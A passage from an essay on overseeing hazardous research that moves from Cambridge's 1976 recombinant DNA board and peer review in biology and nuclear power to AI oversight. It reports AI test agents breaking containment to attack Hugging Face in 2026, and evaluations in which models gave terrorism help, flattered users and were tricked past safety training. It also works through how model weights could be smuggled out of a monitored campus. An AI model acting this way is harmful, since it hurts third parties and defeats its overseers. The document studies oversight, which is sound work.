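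The board also explained in its report why its membership mattered. It said the universities' possible loss of money or staff, which it called the "empathy factor", was "never an issue in the deliberations". Scientists who worked beside the applicants would have found that possible loss harder to ignore.

In February the council turned the recommendations into an ordinance that prohibited P4 experiments and required "strict conformity" with the NIH guidelines for everything else. The ordinance also created the Cambridge Biohazards Committee to oversee the universities' own review committees. Park and Thacher say that a proposal to ban P3 and P4 work indefinitely nearly passed. They report a vote of six to five, which can't be right because the council had nine members.

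A comparison with Ann Arbor shows what the council's power added, because the public there heard much the same controversy but the university kept the decision for itself. In the spring of 1976, the University of Michigan held a two-day public forum on its plans for recombinant DNA, with speakers from across the country and a steady audience of more than 600. Two faculty committees then approved the research almost unanimously, subject to the coming NIH guidelines.

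### What the ordinance cost, and how it lapsed

The extra caution delayed Cambridge's biologists. David Baltimore, a Nobel laureate at MIT, complained to the provost that the ordinance forbade research that was legal under the NIH guidelines. "We need to be cloning now," he wrote. MIT already had a P3 laboratory, but Harvard's biologists had to borrow bench space at MIT, in New York or further away until theirs was ready. Harvard's laboratory was within days of opening when The Harvard Crimson's *Behind the Genetics Controversy* appeared in October 1978, more than two years after the hearings, though construction would have taken part of that time anyway.

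The city's health commissioner, Melvin Chalfen, accepted that many biologists felt "severely handicapped" compared with colleagues elsewhere, but he was not very sympathetic. He thought that if scientists had no organism safe enough for an experiment, they had a reason to create one.

Some of the work moved elsewhere. Walter Gilbert, a Harvard chemist and a founder of the biotechnology company Biogen, feared that the rules would delay his laboratory, so he did important gene-cloning experiments at Porton Down, Britain's biological warfare research centre. This shifted whatever risk the experiments carried from Cambridge residents to people near Porton Down, whom no Massachusetts board could represent.

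Meanwhile, the city's supervision weakened. In the spring of 1979, the chair of the Biohazards Committee reported that so many members had left that the city would soon have no properly constituted committee. In 1980, when Biogen asked about opening a laboratory, officials discovered that a 1978 ordinance had accidentally repealed Cambridge's famous recombinant DNA rules, and that apparently nobody had noticed for roughly two years.

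After the lapse, Harvard and MIT still had to follow the NIH guidelines as a condition of their grants. But the lapse is a discouraging precedent for a standing committee. Hundreds of people came to the hearings in 1976, yet three years later the city could not keep enough volunteers on the committee that enforced the result.

Recombinant DNA research turned out to be much safer than many people had feared. Cambridge Day reports that it has caused no known public health crisis, in Cambridge or anywhere else. This vindicates the board's decision to let the work go ahead, but places with no citizens' board did just as well. Cambridge shows that lay people can understand a technical dispute and reach a sensible decision, but not whether they would have stopped a truly dangerous experiment, because they probably never faced one.

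### Did the board build a biotechnology industry?

Cambridge now has one of the world's densest clusters of biotechnology companies, and 130 of them hold city permits for biological research. Issues in Science and Technology argues that public participation was "essential for building trust" and helped create rules under which research could thrive. Sam Lipson, who now chairs the city's biosafety committee, told Cambridge Day that community oversight was part of the city's appeal to Biogen.

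The companies' own records partly support this. Biogen's American advisers wanted a laboratory close to Harvard and MIT, which in practice meant Cambridge. One investor warned that the local committee would restrict the company. But Biogen's Swiss finance director found no suitable sites in neighbouring Somerville, and officials in nearby Malden had raised concerns about the work. He preferred Cambridge, despite its stricter rules, because "the battle […] has been fought" there.

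Another company, the Genetics Institute, tried two neighbouring cities before it settled in Cambridge in 1982. In late 1980 it planned to move into a former silversmith's works in Somerville, which had no rules on recombinant DNA. Its founder, the Harvard biochemist Mark Ptashne, offered to swallow anything the laboratory made. About 200 residents came to a meeting and were not reassured. An alderman asked how they were supposed to feel about something that had frightened the scientists themselves five years earlier. Somerville refused a permit and began to consider a total ban. The company then tried Boston, in a neighbourhood that had spent years fighting hospitals over a diesel power plant. Hundreds of residents turned out, and the city passed its own ordinance.

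An existing rule, even a strict one, helped a company that had to borrow money and build. Banks and landlords later asked Cambridge's committee for proof that it had approved a company. The industry's trade association promoted ordinances modelled on the city's, and by 2024 ninety communities in the Boston area had passed rules of some kind.

But several facts count against giving the board the main credit. Biogen wanted to be near two great universities, which would have been there without the board. The San Francisco Bay Area also developed a large biotechnology industry, while its companies avoided regulation. Genentech chose South San Francisco partly because it feared that other communities would demand rules, and Cetus put its laboratories outside Berkeley. Cambridge may also have created part of its own advantage over Somerville, since its famous quarrel helped to alarm neighbouring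 communities. In a consultant's 1990 survey of Massachusetts biotechnology companies, two-thirds worried that local regulation would be an obstacle. At most, the evidence supports the claim that settled rules helped Cambridge to win companies that already wanted to be near Boston.

The rules that attracted those companies also differed somewhat from the board's. Biogen negotiated a revised ordinance with the city, which the council passed in 1981 by eight votes to one, with Vellucci against. The company accepted health monitoring, inspections and fees, but refused to let the city reconsider its permit every year, because then "the rug could be pulled out" from under an investment of millions of dollars. The council settled for an annual inspection. Biogen was determined to avoid the kind of continuing right to stop work that a steering committee might hold, so its welcome for Cambridge's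 rules is weak evidence of how a company would receive a committee with that right.

The board also did not build trust quickly. At Biogen's hearings in 1980, a former member speaking as "Mrs. Average Citizen" said that she and her neighbours were "very, very frightened". She had spent months studying the subject, but the factory was a new proposal, with much larger vats of bacteria and 100-year-old wooden sewer pipes nearby. When a fire alarm went off at Biogen on another occasion, the fire brigade would not go in.

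By 1982 no residents came to oppose Biogen's plan for a pilot factory. They may have begun to trust the company, and may also have wanted the jobs and taxes, since the site lay in a district the city had cleared in the 1960s for a space agency headquarters that never came. Mayor Vellucci certainly changed his mind about the money. The head of the Genetics Institute recalled that Vellucci privately promised to "roast" his company at its public hearing, but told him not to worry because he wanted the company in the city.

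### Mice Against Ticks

The scientists behind Mice Against Ticks tried to involve the public before doing any experiments, whereas the Cambridge board came in after Harvard had designed its laboratory. Nantucket and Martha's Vineyard have some of the highest rates of Lyme disease in the United States, and a former chairman of Nantucket's health board estimated that it had directly affected 40% of households. Ticks pick up the bacterium that causes Lyme when they feed on infected animals, especially white-footed mice. Kevin Esvelt proposed giving the mice genes for antibodies against the bacterium, so that they would be born immune, pass the immunity to their young and infect fewer ticks.

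In December 2015 the team held a workshop at MIT to decide whether the idea was worth taking to the islands. Ecologists, molecular biologists, doctors, ethicists and regulators attended, along with representatives from the islands and environmental groups. They judged the plan difficult but possible, and advised the team to approach the islands' boards of health.

The following June three of the scientists presented the idea to about 30 people at a meeting of Nantucket's health board. In July they gave the same talk to health officials from the six towns of Martha's Vineyard, and then to about 100 residents and visitors in a library there. As Buchthal and colleagues describe, they offered three sets of options:

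- **What the mice should resist.** Antibodies could protect them against Lyme disease, against the ticks themselves (which might block every disease the ticks carry), or against both.
- **Where the DNA should come from.** The team could use only DNA from white-footed mice. Ready-made antibody genes from laboratory mice and humans would speed up the work, and viral sequences would probably strengthen the resistance.
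- **How to introduce the mice.** The team could release enough of them in spring, when wild mice are scarce, to spread the genes by ordinary breeding. Or it could try a local gene drive, designed to spread the genes from far fewer mice and then die out.

The scientists ruled out a self-propagating gene drive regardless of the residents' views, because it would probably spread to the mainland and then to every population of the species. They said the local version was still theoretical, but they would pursue it if the residents asked.

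In an informal show of hands, people strongly preferred mice that resisted both Lyme disease and ticks. The scientists took no count on the source of the DNA, but they concluded from conversations after the meetings that a smaller majority wanted only native mouse DNA if possible. That preference ruled out a gene drive based on CRISPR, because that gene-editing tool comes from bacteria. Laboratory work began only after these first meetings.

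The residents' wishes changed the science considerably. To use native DNA, the team had to vaccinate white-footed mice, isolate the cells that made useful antibodies and copy their genes, even though published antibodies from other species were already available. It also had to plan to breed and release many more mice. A researcher seeking only public approval would probably not have accepted so much extra work.

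By 2019 the team had candidate antibodies to test, but nobody had yet made heritable changes to the genes of white-footed mice. The team planned to breed resistant mice and release them first on small, mostly uninhabited private islands. It would compare those islands with others that received ordinary mice or none, have independent experts analyse the results, and then let each community decide. If islanders changed their minds, people could in principle trap the altered mice and replace them with wild ones.

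Residents had shaped the design through early consultation, but they had not yet faced a hard decision. Sam Telford, a member of the team, had worked on tick-borne disease with one island for 30 years and the other for 20, and had persuaded neither to commit to any measure against it. Residents may therefore refuse the release even if they are happy to guide the research.

### Who chose the members and the questions

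Cambridge's city manager picked people with no stake in the research, and the elected council could reject their advice. The board was therefore independent of Harvard but still linked to voters through the council. Park and Thacher admired the result but warned that the same procedure might not work elsewhere, since a less independent official could appoint a more compliant board. They thought the members succeeded partly because some of them understood political power, and partly because dissenting scientists nearby were willing to testify. Without that testimony, the board would have had to rely on the research's advocates to describe its risks.

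The island participants were whoever came to a meeting about ticks on a summer evening, and they may have been unusually worried about Lyme disease or unusually interested in science. The library audience included visitors, who took part in the show of hands although they could not vote in the town. A show of hands also lets everyone see how their neighbours feel. The team used the results as a guide, not a vote, and later meetings broadly confirmed them, but about 130 people on two islands are weak evidence of what a community wants.

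The researchers also had influence because they wrote the options and interpreted the answers. None of the three sets asked residents to choose between engineered mice and, for example, killing most of the deer on which the ticks breed. The team included a social scientist and an ethicist, but the biologists prepared the choices about DNA without them. The biologists later promised to seek their help in interpreting what residents said. Buchthal and colleagues also don't say who would ultimately decide on a release, only that the team wanted to work through existing local institutions. This could matter a great deal on Martha's Vineyard, where six towns could vote differently about mice that would cross town boundaries.

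Both groups worked on narrow questions. The Cambridge board considered health and safety, and said that the "philosophical issues" of genetic engineering were outside its job. Park and Thacher regretted that it never asked who would benefit from the technology or what people might do with it. But the restriction probably helped nine strangers agree, because people can agree on testing a sewer even if they disagree about whether humans should redesign life.

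### Cambridge as a model for AI

In June 2026 the MIT Museum marked the fiftieth anniversary of the hearings with a symposium, and a local theatre restaged them. The museum's director, Michael John Gorman, then argued in the Observer that Cambridge's board was a forgotten blueprint for governing AI. In a passage quoted by MIT News, he wrote that the debate about AI offers only "reckless acceleration or fearful prohibition", whereas Cambridge had found "a third path" by involving the public. Luis Campos, a historian of science at Rice University who wrote an essay on the hearings for the journal Science, made a more modest comparison in the university's *From recombinant DNA to AI* (2026). He said that the technologies differ but people weigh their promise and risks in familiar ways.

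Gorman claims more than the history supports. MIT Program in Science, Technology, and Society's *Michael John Gorman Publishes Op-Ed in the Observer* (2026) quotes his statement that the residents "were trusted to weigh an existential risk", but their task was to judge a danger to health in one city. He also credits them with the safety of the research and the local boom, although the research proved safe in places without a board and the boom had other causes.

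Parts of the comparison hold. In both fields, researchers wrote most of the early safety rules, and some of their colleagues publicly disagreed with them. The Cambridge board members could notice when an expert was relying on an assumption without becoming biologists themselves. A lay board could question an AI company's safety claims in the same way if it could also hear from specialists outside the company. The NIH's containment levels let Cambridge forbid P4 work and allow P3, instead of banning or permitting all of the research. AI rules could also separate experiments by hazard if developers and regulators agreed on how to measure hazard.

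The differences are larger. Cambridge's residents had an obvious claim to decide because they lived beside the laboratory and would probably have caught any new disease first. The danger also extended beyond the city. Daniel Branton, who chaired Harvard's biohazards committee, said in 1976 that if an organism escaped "we might as well be talking about the world". In contrast, people who lived near OpenAI's computers were no more exposed to the attack on Hugging Face than anyone else.

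The city had a say only because Harvard also needed a special building, which required a permit. A large data centre needs permits too. But a P3 laboratory's ventilation gives a fair idea of the work inside, whereas a data centre looks much the same whether the company is using its chips to answer customers' questions or to run a hazardous test. The company can switch between the two without any building work.

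Cambridge had clear legal power, and its applicants could not easily leave. In the 1980s, in a case about toxic chemicals, the highest court in Massachusetts confirmed that towns could pass stricter health rules than the federal government's. Cities and states have less certain powers over AI. Harvard was not going to move away to avoid Cambridge's rules, although Gilbert did move some of his experiments to Porton Down. An AI company could move a test to a data centre in another state much faster.

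Secrecy would also make a public inquiry harder. Harvard and MIT scientists could explain their planned experiments at open meetings because they meant to publish the results. An AI company with trade secrets would not want to be so open. Cambridge's board did hold some closed sessions, but a board that heard most of its evidence in private would be much less public than Cambridge's.

Time is probably the most serious difference. The board needed more than four months for one decision, and the wait did biology no lasting damage. At OpenAI in 2026, only two weeks separated the alert of 27 June from the intrusion into Hugging Face. But Cambridge's board never tried to work that fast, because it set conditions for whole classes of experiments and left daily supervision to others. A residents' board for AI could do the same, for instance by deciding months in advance what protections a company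 must have before it tests a model's hacking ability with the safeguards off. Someone else, with live access and the authority to act within hours, would still have to interpret alerts as they arrived, even on weekends.

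## Can researchers oversee one another?

Cambridge's residents took more than four months to decide, partly because they had to learn the subject first. A committee of AI researchers could start at once. Its members could read a test log, and many of them would have seen similar experiments go wrong. But they would belong to the same profession as the people they judged, and some might work for companies that run the same risks.

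Specialists in several fields already oversee one another in roughly this way. University scientists review their colleagues' hazardous biology, and nuclear engineers inspect other companies' power plants. In AI, one testing organisation appointed a committee to oversee its own experiments, and two competing developers tested each other's models. Of these reviewers, only the biologists can refuse permission for an experiment.

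### Biologists reviewing their colleagues

The NIH's 1976 safety guidelines are still the basis of American biosafety rules, according to the National Academies' *Supporting Responsible Innovation of Synthetic Cells* (2026). They depend on institutional biosafety committees, local groups that review genetic research before it starts. An institution that takes NIH money for such research must have one. *Designing an Artificial Intelligence Research Review Committee* (Jordan, 2019) reports that 1,362 committees were registered that September.

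Each committee needs at least five members, who together must understand the genetic techniques involved. At least two must be unaffiliated with the institution and represent the surrounding community's interest in health and the environment. If the institution does large-scale or high-containment work, the committee must also include a biosafety officer. Members may not review their own projects, but the institution chooses the whole committee, including the unaffiliated members.

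A scientist describes the planned work, and the committee considers how dangerous the organism is, how it spreads, and whether a vaccine or treatment exists. It then decides what containment the work needs. Routine experiments can begin as soon as the scientist notifies the committee, more hazardous ones need its approval first, and a few also need approval from the NIH's director. Members mostly judge a written plan, so they may not see what happens in the lab. They still have real power, because the NIH can withdraw funding from an institution that breaks the rules.

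It is hard to tell how many accidents this prevents. The National Academies point out that laboratory safety depends heavily on human error and how organisations work, which are difficult to measure. The committees' records were also hard to get. In 2004 the Sunshine Project, which campaigned against biological weapons, asked committees across the country for their minutes and reported that many could not or would not produce usable ones.

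The group's requests later exposed a serious failure. In 2006 a laboratory worker at Texas A&M University caught brucellosis, a bacterial disease that the laboratory was studying. The university's internal safety system did not report the infection. The university told the federal authorities only in 2007, after a campaigner from the Sunshine Project, who had a right to see its records, asked for them. The government then suspended the university's research on dangerous pathogens.

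Institutions used to release the minutes of their biosafety committees only on request. Since June 2025 the NIH has required them to post the minutes online, and it has made the committees' membership lists public. Outsiders can now check whether a committee meets and what it approves, though the minutes can still leave out the reasoning behind a decision.

### Jordan's committee for AI research

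Jordan, a public administration scholar then at Virginia Tech, proposed similar committees for AI. She considered the boards that review research on people and on animals, but thought biosafety committees were the best model because they also deal with research whose dangers are poorly understood.

Her committee would have at least seven "human members" with expertise in designing and programming AI, including at least one from outside the institution. It could therefore have a smaller share of outsiders than a biosafety committee. As AI systems became more capable, one member would speak for the systems' own interests. A named official would accept responsibility for the institution's compliance. The committee would judge only a project's risk of harm, not the value of AI research as a whole.

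Jordan also wanted a public register of projects, like those for clinical trials. She expected companies to object that it would reveal trade secrets, and answered that drug companies already register trials without revealing theirs. For the riskiest projects she proposed a federal committee, which Congress would have to authorise. Biology once had a similar body, a 15-member national committee that held public hearings on unusually worrying projects. In 2019 the NIH gave it the broader job of discussing new technologies.

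The scheme sorts AI systems into four risk groups. A game that adapts to its player belongs in group 1, and a superintelligent system that could copy itself beyond human control belongs in group 4. The table gives some of Jordan's examples beside their biological counterparts.

| Review needed | Genetic research | AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Local committee and national authority | Making a microbe resistant to a drug used against it | Deploying a system with no reliable "kill switch" |
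| Local approval, with national advice or a national decision on containment | Cloning the gene for a very potent toxin | Deploying a self-replicating system on a loosely controlled network |
| Local approval before starting | Testing some altered microbes on animals | Trying out a learning algorithm with no human contact |
| Notifying the local committee | Breeding some genetically altered rodents | Reverse-engineering an existing system |
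| None | Buying altered rodents | Demonstrating a system cut off from any network |

This scheme might have underrated the danger of OpenAI's hacking test in July 2026. It applies the strictest review mainly to deployed systems and a lighter review to contained ones. OpenAI thought its test was contained, so a committee would have caught the danger only if it had questioned the isolation itself. Reviewers have much less experience judging software isolation than judging air locks.

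The categories also overlap. Projects in group 3 appear at three levels of review, so two committees could treat the same experiment differently. Jordan knew of this problem from medical ethics boards, whose demands vary widely when the definition of risk is vague. She also warned that institutions can pack committees or let powerful interests capture them, and that researchers may start to evade a committee they find slow or unfair.

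She also observes that the existence of an accrediting body for animal laboratories seems to calm some public concern, even though researchers have questioned whether accreditation improves the animals' care. An AI committee could similarly reassure people without making the research safer.

Universities already send some AI projects to their ordinary research ethics committees. *Ethics Review of AI research* (Kerasidou, Melham and colleagues, 2025) describes a workshop that Oxford held in March 2024 to find out how well its committees handled these projects. Participants thought the system was a good basis but perhaps too slow, since the best technique for a study might change between its approval and its start. They suggested keeping a panel of AI specialists on call and reviewing projects periodically instead of once. Some feared that committees would be too strict just because AI was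 new.

The participants were Oxford researchers and committee members, who might be inclined to find Oxford's system broadly sound. Their committees also have a narrower purpose than a steering committee would. They mainly protect people who take part in research, and Hugging Face's users were not taking part in OpenAI's research.

### Inspections by other nuclear operators

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling water, and part of the reactor core melted. Operators at Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio, had recovered from nearly the same fault 18 months earlier, but the crew at Three Mile Island had not learned from that incident.

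A presidential commission urged the nuclear industry to set its own standards of excellence and check that companies met them. By the end of the year, the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which every American nuclear operator belongs to.

INPO sends a team to each plant about every two years. The team includes engineers on loan from other companies, who know what a well-run control room looks like. Over roughly two weeks, the team watches crews, interviews staff and reads records, so it sees far more of the actual work than a biosafety committee usually does. INPO then grades the plant from 1, the best, to 5.

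INPO cannot close a plant, but it can put pressure on one by giving it a bad grade. The political scientist Joseph Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), describes how INPO announces the grades at a closed meeting of the utilities' chief executives, where those with poorly graded plants have to face their peers. The industry's mutual insurer also charges more to cover these plants. Other companies want a bad plant to improve because a second accident could turn the public against all of them.

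That pressure did not always work. INPO repeatedly criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania during the 1980s, with little effect. In March 1987 the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO then sent the owner a scathing assessment of its management, and the company's top executives left.

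American reactors produced less than 60% of their potential output in 1980 and about 90% by the early 2000s, and emergency shutdowns became far less common. INPO probably deserves some credit, but the regulator also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and electricity markets gave owners new reasons to run plants well. Peers and regulators could miss the same problem. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse found that acid had corroded through most of the steel in part of the reactor's lid. Neither INPO's teams nor the government's inspectors had caught the damage in time.

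Nuclear plants are open to other operators, but INPO keeps its grades and reports from the public, including people who live near the plants, so that staff will speak frankly. A campaign group sued to see some reports that INPO had shared with the regulator, and in 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the government could withhold them.

AI developers could copy the inspections more easily than the motives behind them. In 1979 most utilities were regional monopolies, so an inspector from one utility could take home another's maintenance method without harming it. An inspector from a rival AI company might take home a training method worth billions. An AI company could also gain customers from a competitor's accident.

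Still, when one AI company fails, the others share some of the consequences. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued only OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack. But both OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to outside assessments in an accord at the White House. If the public and the government increasingly blame the whole industry for one company's mistakes, the companies will have more reason to inspect each other properly.

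### METR's committee over its own tests

Organisations that look for dangerous abilities in AI models can also create dangers. ARC Evals, a non-profit that announced its new name, METR, in December 2023, tested early on whether GPT-4 could copy itself and acquire money without human help. Such a test has to give the model some chance to succeed, and a detailed account of how to draw out an ability could help someone who wants to use that ability.

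ARC Evals said in *Catastrophic Risk Oversight Committee* that it should impose a risk on society only if the risk was small compared with those AI developers impose, and brought a proportionate benefit. It appointed an outside committee to advise on the decisions that could do the most damage. The committee could not bind the organisation, but if it thought ARC Evals was failing in its responsibility, it could say so publicly.

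This gave the committee more influence than a private adviser would have. METR depends on its reputation for caution, and public criticism from committee members it had chosen itself would be embarrassing. But the members could not criticise an experiment they hadn't been told about. The standard is also lenient, because a testing group could impose more risk as the companies became more reckless and still meet the standard's first half.

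It is unclear whether the committee still operates. In December 2025, METR's website still carried the description, which used a name the organisation had dropped two years earlier. No criticism by the committee appears to have become public. That could mean that METR behaved well, that private advice was enough, or that the committee had little to do.

The question matters more now that METR assesses risks inside other companies. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that Anthropic agreed in October 2026 to give six METR employees access similar to its own risk team's. An organisation that checks the most advanced developers should be able to explain who checks its own hazardous work. A committee provides weak oversight if it has no right to stop a test and its members' activity is unknown.

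### Anthropic and OpenAI test each other's models

Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's public models in June and early July 2025. They used the paid interfaces that outside programmers use, with some of the models' external safety filters relaxed. They showed each other the results before publishing them on 27 August.

*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports Anthropic's half of the exercise. The main tool was an agent built on Claude, Anthropic's model. It invented difficult situations from 250 starting instructions, played the user in long conversations, and passed the transcripts to another copy of Claude for scoring. People then checked a selection.

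They found no model from either company severely misaligned, meaning badly at odds with what its developers intended. Overall, OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers, behaved as well as Anthropic's models or better. But GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 gave simulated users detailed help with making drugs and bombs and planning terrorist attacks, often after only a simple request. Every model except o3 also showed some sycophancy, or excessive eagerness to please, and some models encouraged users who appeared delusional.

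OpenAI (2025) found that Claude models were good at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them, but somewhat easier than o3 to trick into breaking their safety training. On a set of hard factual questions, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the time. OpenAI's models declined less often and made more false statements.

The exercise partly supports the idea that rivals will expose each other's faults, because Anthropic published its finding that the GPT models were ready to help with terrorism. It also praised o3 above some of its own models, so it didn't simply use the tests to attack a competitor. OpenAI wrote that Anthropic's criticisms mostly matched problems it was already working on. OpenAI learned more about behaviour outside its usual priorities from the less familiar tests, such as whether a model would report its user's wrongdoing to the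 press.

The testers were experts on their own company's models but not on the other's. Anthropic had written its testing software for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors with its tools in about 6% of conversations, almost certainly because the set-up was unfamiliar. OpenAI found that mistakes by its automatic grader had made Claude look worse than o3 on one test. A peer group would need time to learn each laboratory's systems before it could judge an urgent alert there.

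The tests also came too late to prevent anything, because all the models were already on sale and OpenAI had released a successor, GPT-5, by the time the results appeared. Neither company could delay the other's work. The arrangement would not have covered the internal research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

### Why the exercise was not repeated

Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access to Claude shortly after the tests, alleging that OpenAI had broken its terms by using Claude data to compete with it, according to iAfrica's *OpenAI and Anthropic Partner on Rare Joint Safety Tests*. Researchers at both companies still wanted to continue, and Anthropic's Nicholas Carlini hoped that such tests would become a "regular practice". Bowman and colleagues, however, expected joint exercises to remain a small part of Anthropic's testing because they took so much organising. They thought that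 publishing the tests for anyone to use would reach more developers.

OpenAI and Anthropic later discussed a second round of testing each other's models. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI*, published in September 2026, reported that the talks took place before that summer's security incidents. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*, writes that the proposed agreement was legally binding, covered only models already on sale, and would have stopped either company from keeping the other's data. Rai describes the negotiations as continuing, but Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, cites a report that the companies abandoned the deal for unknown reasons. Either way, no second exchange of results seems to have followed.

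Ehsan, who writes for an investment website, suggests two reasons a company's lawyers might object to letting a rival test its model. The rival would learn where the model is weak, and could use the model's answers to train a cheaper imitation, a practice called distillation. If the rival also warned of a danger in writing, and the company released the model anyway and someone was hurt, the victim's lawyers could use the warning to show that the company knew. A company that refuses to take part avoids both problems, which is another reason for a common rule. The explanation is plausible, but Ehsan has no direct evidence that it was the actual one.

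Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with both, made a more ambitious proposal in July 2026. He suggested that the leading developers hold a call every few weeks to discuss safety problems and review each other's models before release, with the government as a last resort, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*. In September he said that three or four Chinese companies should join. He compared the present system to companies marking their own homework. The Chilean newspaper La Tercera reported in *Elon Musk propone que las grandes empresas de IA prueben los modelos* that his competitors had not accepted the idea.

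The regular calls may be the most useful part of Musk's plan. If the first developer whose test agents reached real computers in 2026 had promptly told the other developers, they could have checked their own test systems. Sharing such a warning reveals far less than letting a rival probe a new model.

### Would peers be strict enough?

Peers who review each other repeatedly have reasons to go easy. If Anthropic's reviewers delay an OpenAI experiment, OpenAI's reviewers may later delay one of Anthropic's. Rivalry could also make reviewers too strict, since a company gains when its competitor has to wait. These two motives won't reliably cancel out. A committee could reduce both by drawing reviewers from several companies and publishing their reasons, but more people would then have to see the secret work.

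Honest reviewers can still share a blind spot, as the biologists at Asilomar did when they largely left aside whether to do the research at all. AI researchers who have spent their careers building larger models may assume that someone must build the next one. Their expertise would help them check whether a test computer is isolated, but not judge whether the test is worth the risk to strangers.

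Peer review can also strengthen the companies that run it. Ehsan warns that two dominant laboratories could certify each other's models and make it harder for smaller companies to enter the market, without improving safety much. Large companies can afford testing more easily. They might also cite their own scheme as proof that they need no regulator, although INPO's record at Peach Bottom suggests that peer inspection works best when a strong regulator backs it.

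Peers who agree to be cautious can be accused of collusion. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly supported slowing the pace of AI development. Critics called this a cartel, as IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok* reports. Competitors who agree to hold back a product can break antitrust law even if they believe the product is dangerous. An agreement to exchange accident reports is easier to defend than an agreement on who may train what, so the peer groups that companies can set up on their own with the least legal risk may also have the least power to stop dangerous work.

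## How far could an AI laboratory be opened, and what would leak?

If AI companies inspected each other, the inspectors might pass secrets to their own companies. One remedy is to show them less. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (July 2026) instead proposes publishing nearly all the research, so that a rival could learn little from a visit that it couldn't already read online.

The proposal is part of "Plan A", a scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow AI development, so that superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The plan has six authors, including Thomas Larsen and Daniel Kokotajlo, according to the *AI 2040 Plan A thread* on the Effective Altruism Forum. They call it a recommendation, not a prediction. In 2025 Kokotajlo asked companies to disclose more about their models. Plan A would also require them to disclose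 how they build those models.

### From the data centre to the public

The plan first separates inference data centres from research data centres. Inference data centres run finished models for customers, and would be limited to models on an approved list. Customers could send in any request, but only verified answers from the model could leave. Research data centres would handle all training runs and experiments. The danger is that a company could use a research data centre to start an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve their own successors faster and faster.

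Technology companies would still own the research data centres, which would stand together on shared campuses. American and Chinese auditors, with monitoring devices, would check that every company's machines recorded what they did. The records would go into two databases inside the campus:

- The opaque internal database would hold the weights, some of the training data and settings, and the activations, which are the intermediate numbers a model computes as it works. Nobody could look at its contents directly, including the company's own researchers.
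- The transparent internal database would hold everything else, such as code, prompts, and the reasoning that models write out before they answer. Only people on the campus could read it directly.

A third, public database would record everything that went into or out of the campus, along with what the companies' researchers did on its computers. Anyone could request a document from the transparent database or ask an AI system to search the records and write a short report. The document or report would then be available to everybody.

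The outgoing connection would carry only about 1 megabyte a second, mainly to stop anyone from smuggling out the model weights. People would bid for its bandwidth in a continuous auction. Winning bidders could choose what to send off campus, but the public database would receive a copy.

Outsiders could also buy computing time on the campus and use it as the companies' researchers do. They could watch a model's errors fall during training, experiment on partly trained versions, or retrain a model slightly to see how its behaviour changed.

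The plan's rules for AI systems depend on what people use them for. Systems that do AI research would have to run on the campus under the strictest controls. Systems that help to build robots or chip-making equipment, or that assist research relevant to engineered pandemics, could run in inference data centres but would have to keep logs, which guards would carry to the campus for safety researchers to study. Most other use could go unrecorded, although only models behind the frontier would offer full privacy.

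These rules would give all outsiders the same rights, but richer ones could do more with them. A university might be able to afford to test a half-trained model, but it could not repeat a frontier training run. Outsiders who paid more would also get the material they requested off the campus first. The compulsory public copy makes this less serious, since a company that outbid a charity would still have to share what it bought. But a rich company could buy up capacity to delay the release of an embarrassing log.

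### Why weights can stay and ideas cannot

At 1 megabyte a second, a terabyte (a million megabytes) would take about 11.6 days to leave the laboratory. A written description of a new training method might fill 100 kilobytes and would leave in a tenth of a second.

The table adds a weight file for a hypothetical model made of one trillion numbers. Each number takes up two bytes, so the file is 2 terabytes. The last column assumes that a smuggler can secretly use only 1% of the connection.

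| What leaves | Size | Using the whole connection | Using 1% of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description of a method | 100 kilobytes | 0.1 seconds | 10 seconds |
| Code for an experiment | 10 megabytes | 10 seconds | 17 minutes |
| Data | 1 terabyte | 11.6 days | 3.2 years |
| Illustrative model weights | 2 terabytes | 23 days | 6.3 years |

The weight file is 20 million times as large as the description. Limiting how much data the connection can carry can therefore prevent the weights from leaking while still letting people read about the research, but a limit low enough to keep ideas from leaking would also stop people from reading about it.

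The blogger Scott Alexander, who contributed some writing to the plan, claims in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that stealing the weights over the network would take decades. A thief using the whole connection would need that long only if the file were larger than about 600 terabytes. Stealing the illustrative model would take decades only if the thief could use no more than about 0.3% of the connection. A thief could also compress the weights to half a byte per number, which would shrink the file to half a terabyte, and send it out over the whole connection in six days.

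Most of the protection would therefore have to come from the auction and the public copy. Outsiders would probably notice if somebody paid to send out meaningless data for three weeks, so a thief would have to hide small pieces of the file in ordinary-looking reports.

Someone could also carry the weights out, since two terabytes fit on a drive small enough to hide in a pocket. Alexander's version of the plan therefore has guards search people as they come and go. Companies would also have to send the weights from research to inference data centres over a much faster connection, and the inference data centres would need equally good security.

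The limit on outgoing data would do little to contain a misbehaving AI agent, and the plan relies on other controls for that. The commands an agent needs to break into another company's server may take up only a few kilobytes, so a similar limit would probably not have stopped OpenAI's agents from attacking Hugging Face.

The connection could carry a hundred 10-kilobyte reports every second, or more than eight million a day, which is fairly generous for readers. But the raw logs from thousands of agents could easily exceed its capacity, so outsiders would often depend on summaries written by an AI system on the campus. This would be a problem if they wanted to know whether that same system was trustworthy.

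### Four ways to run a research site

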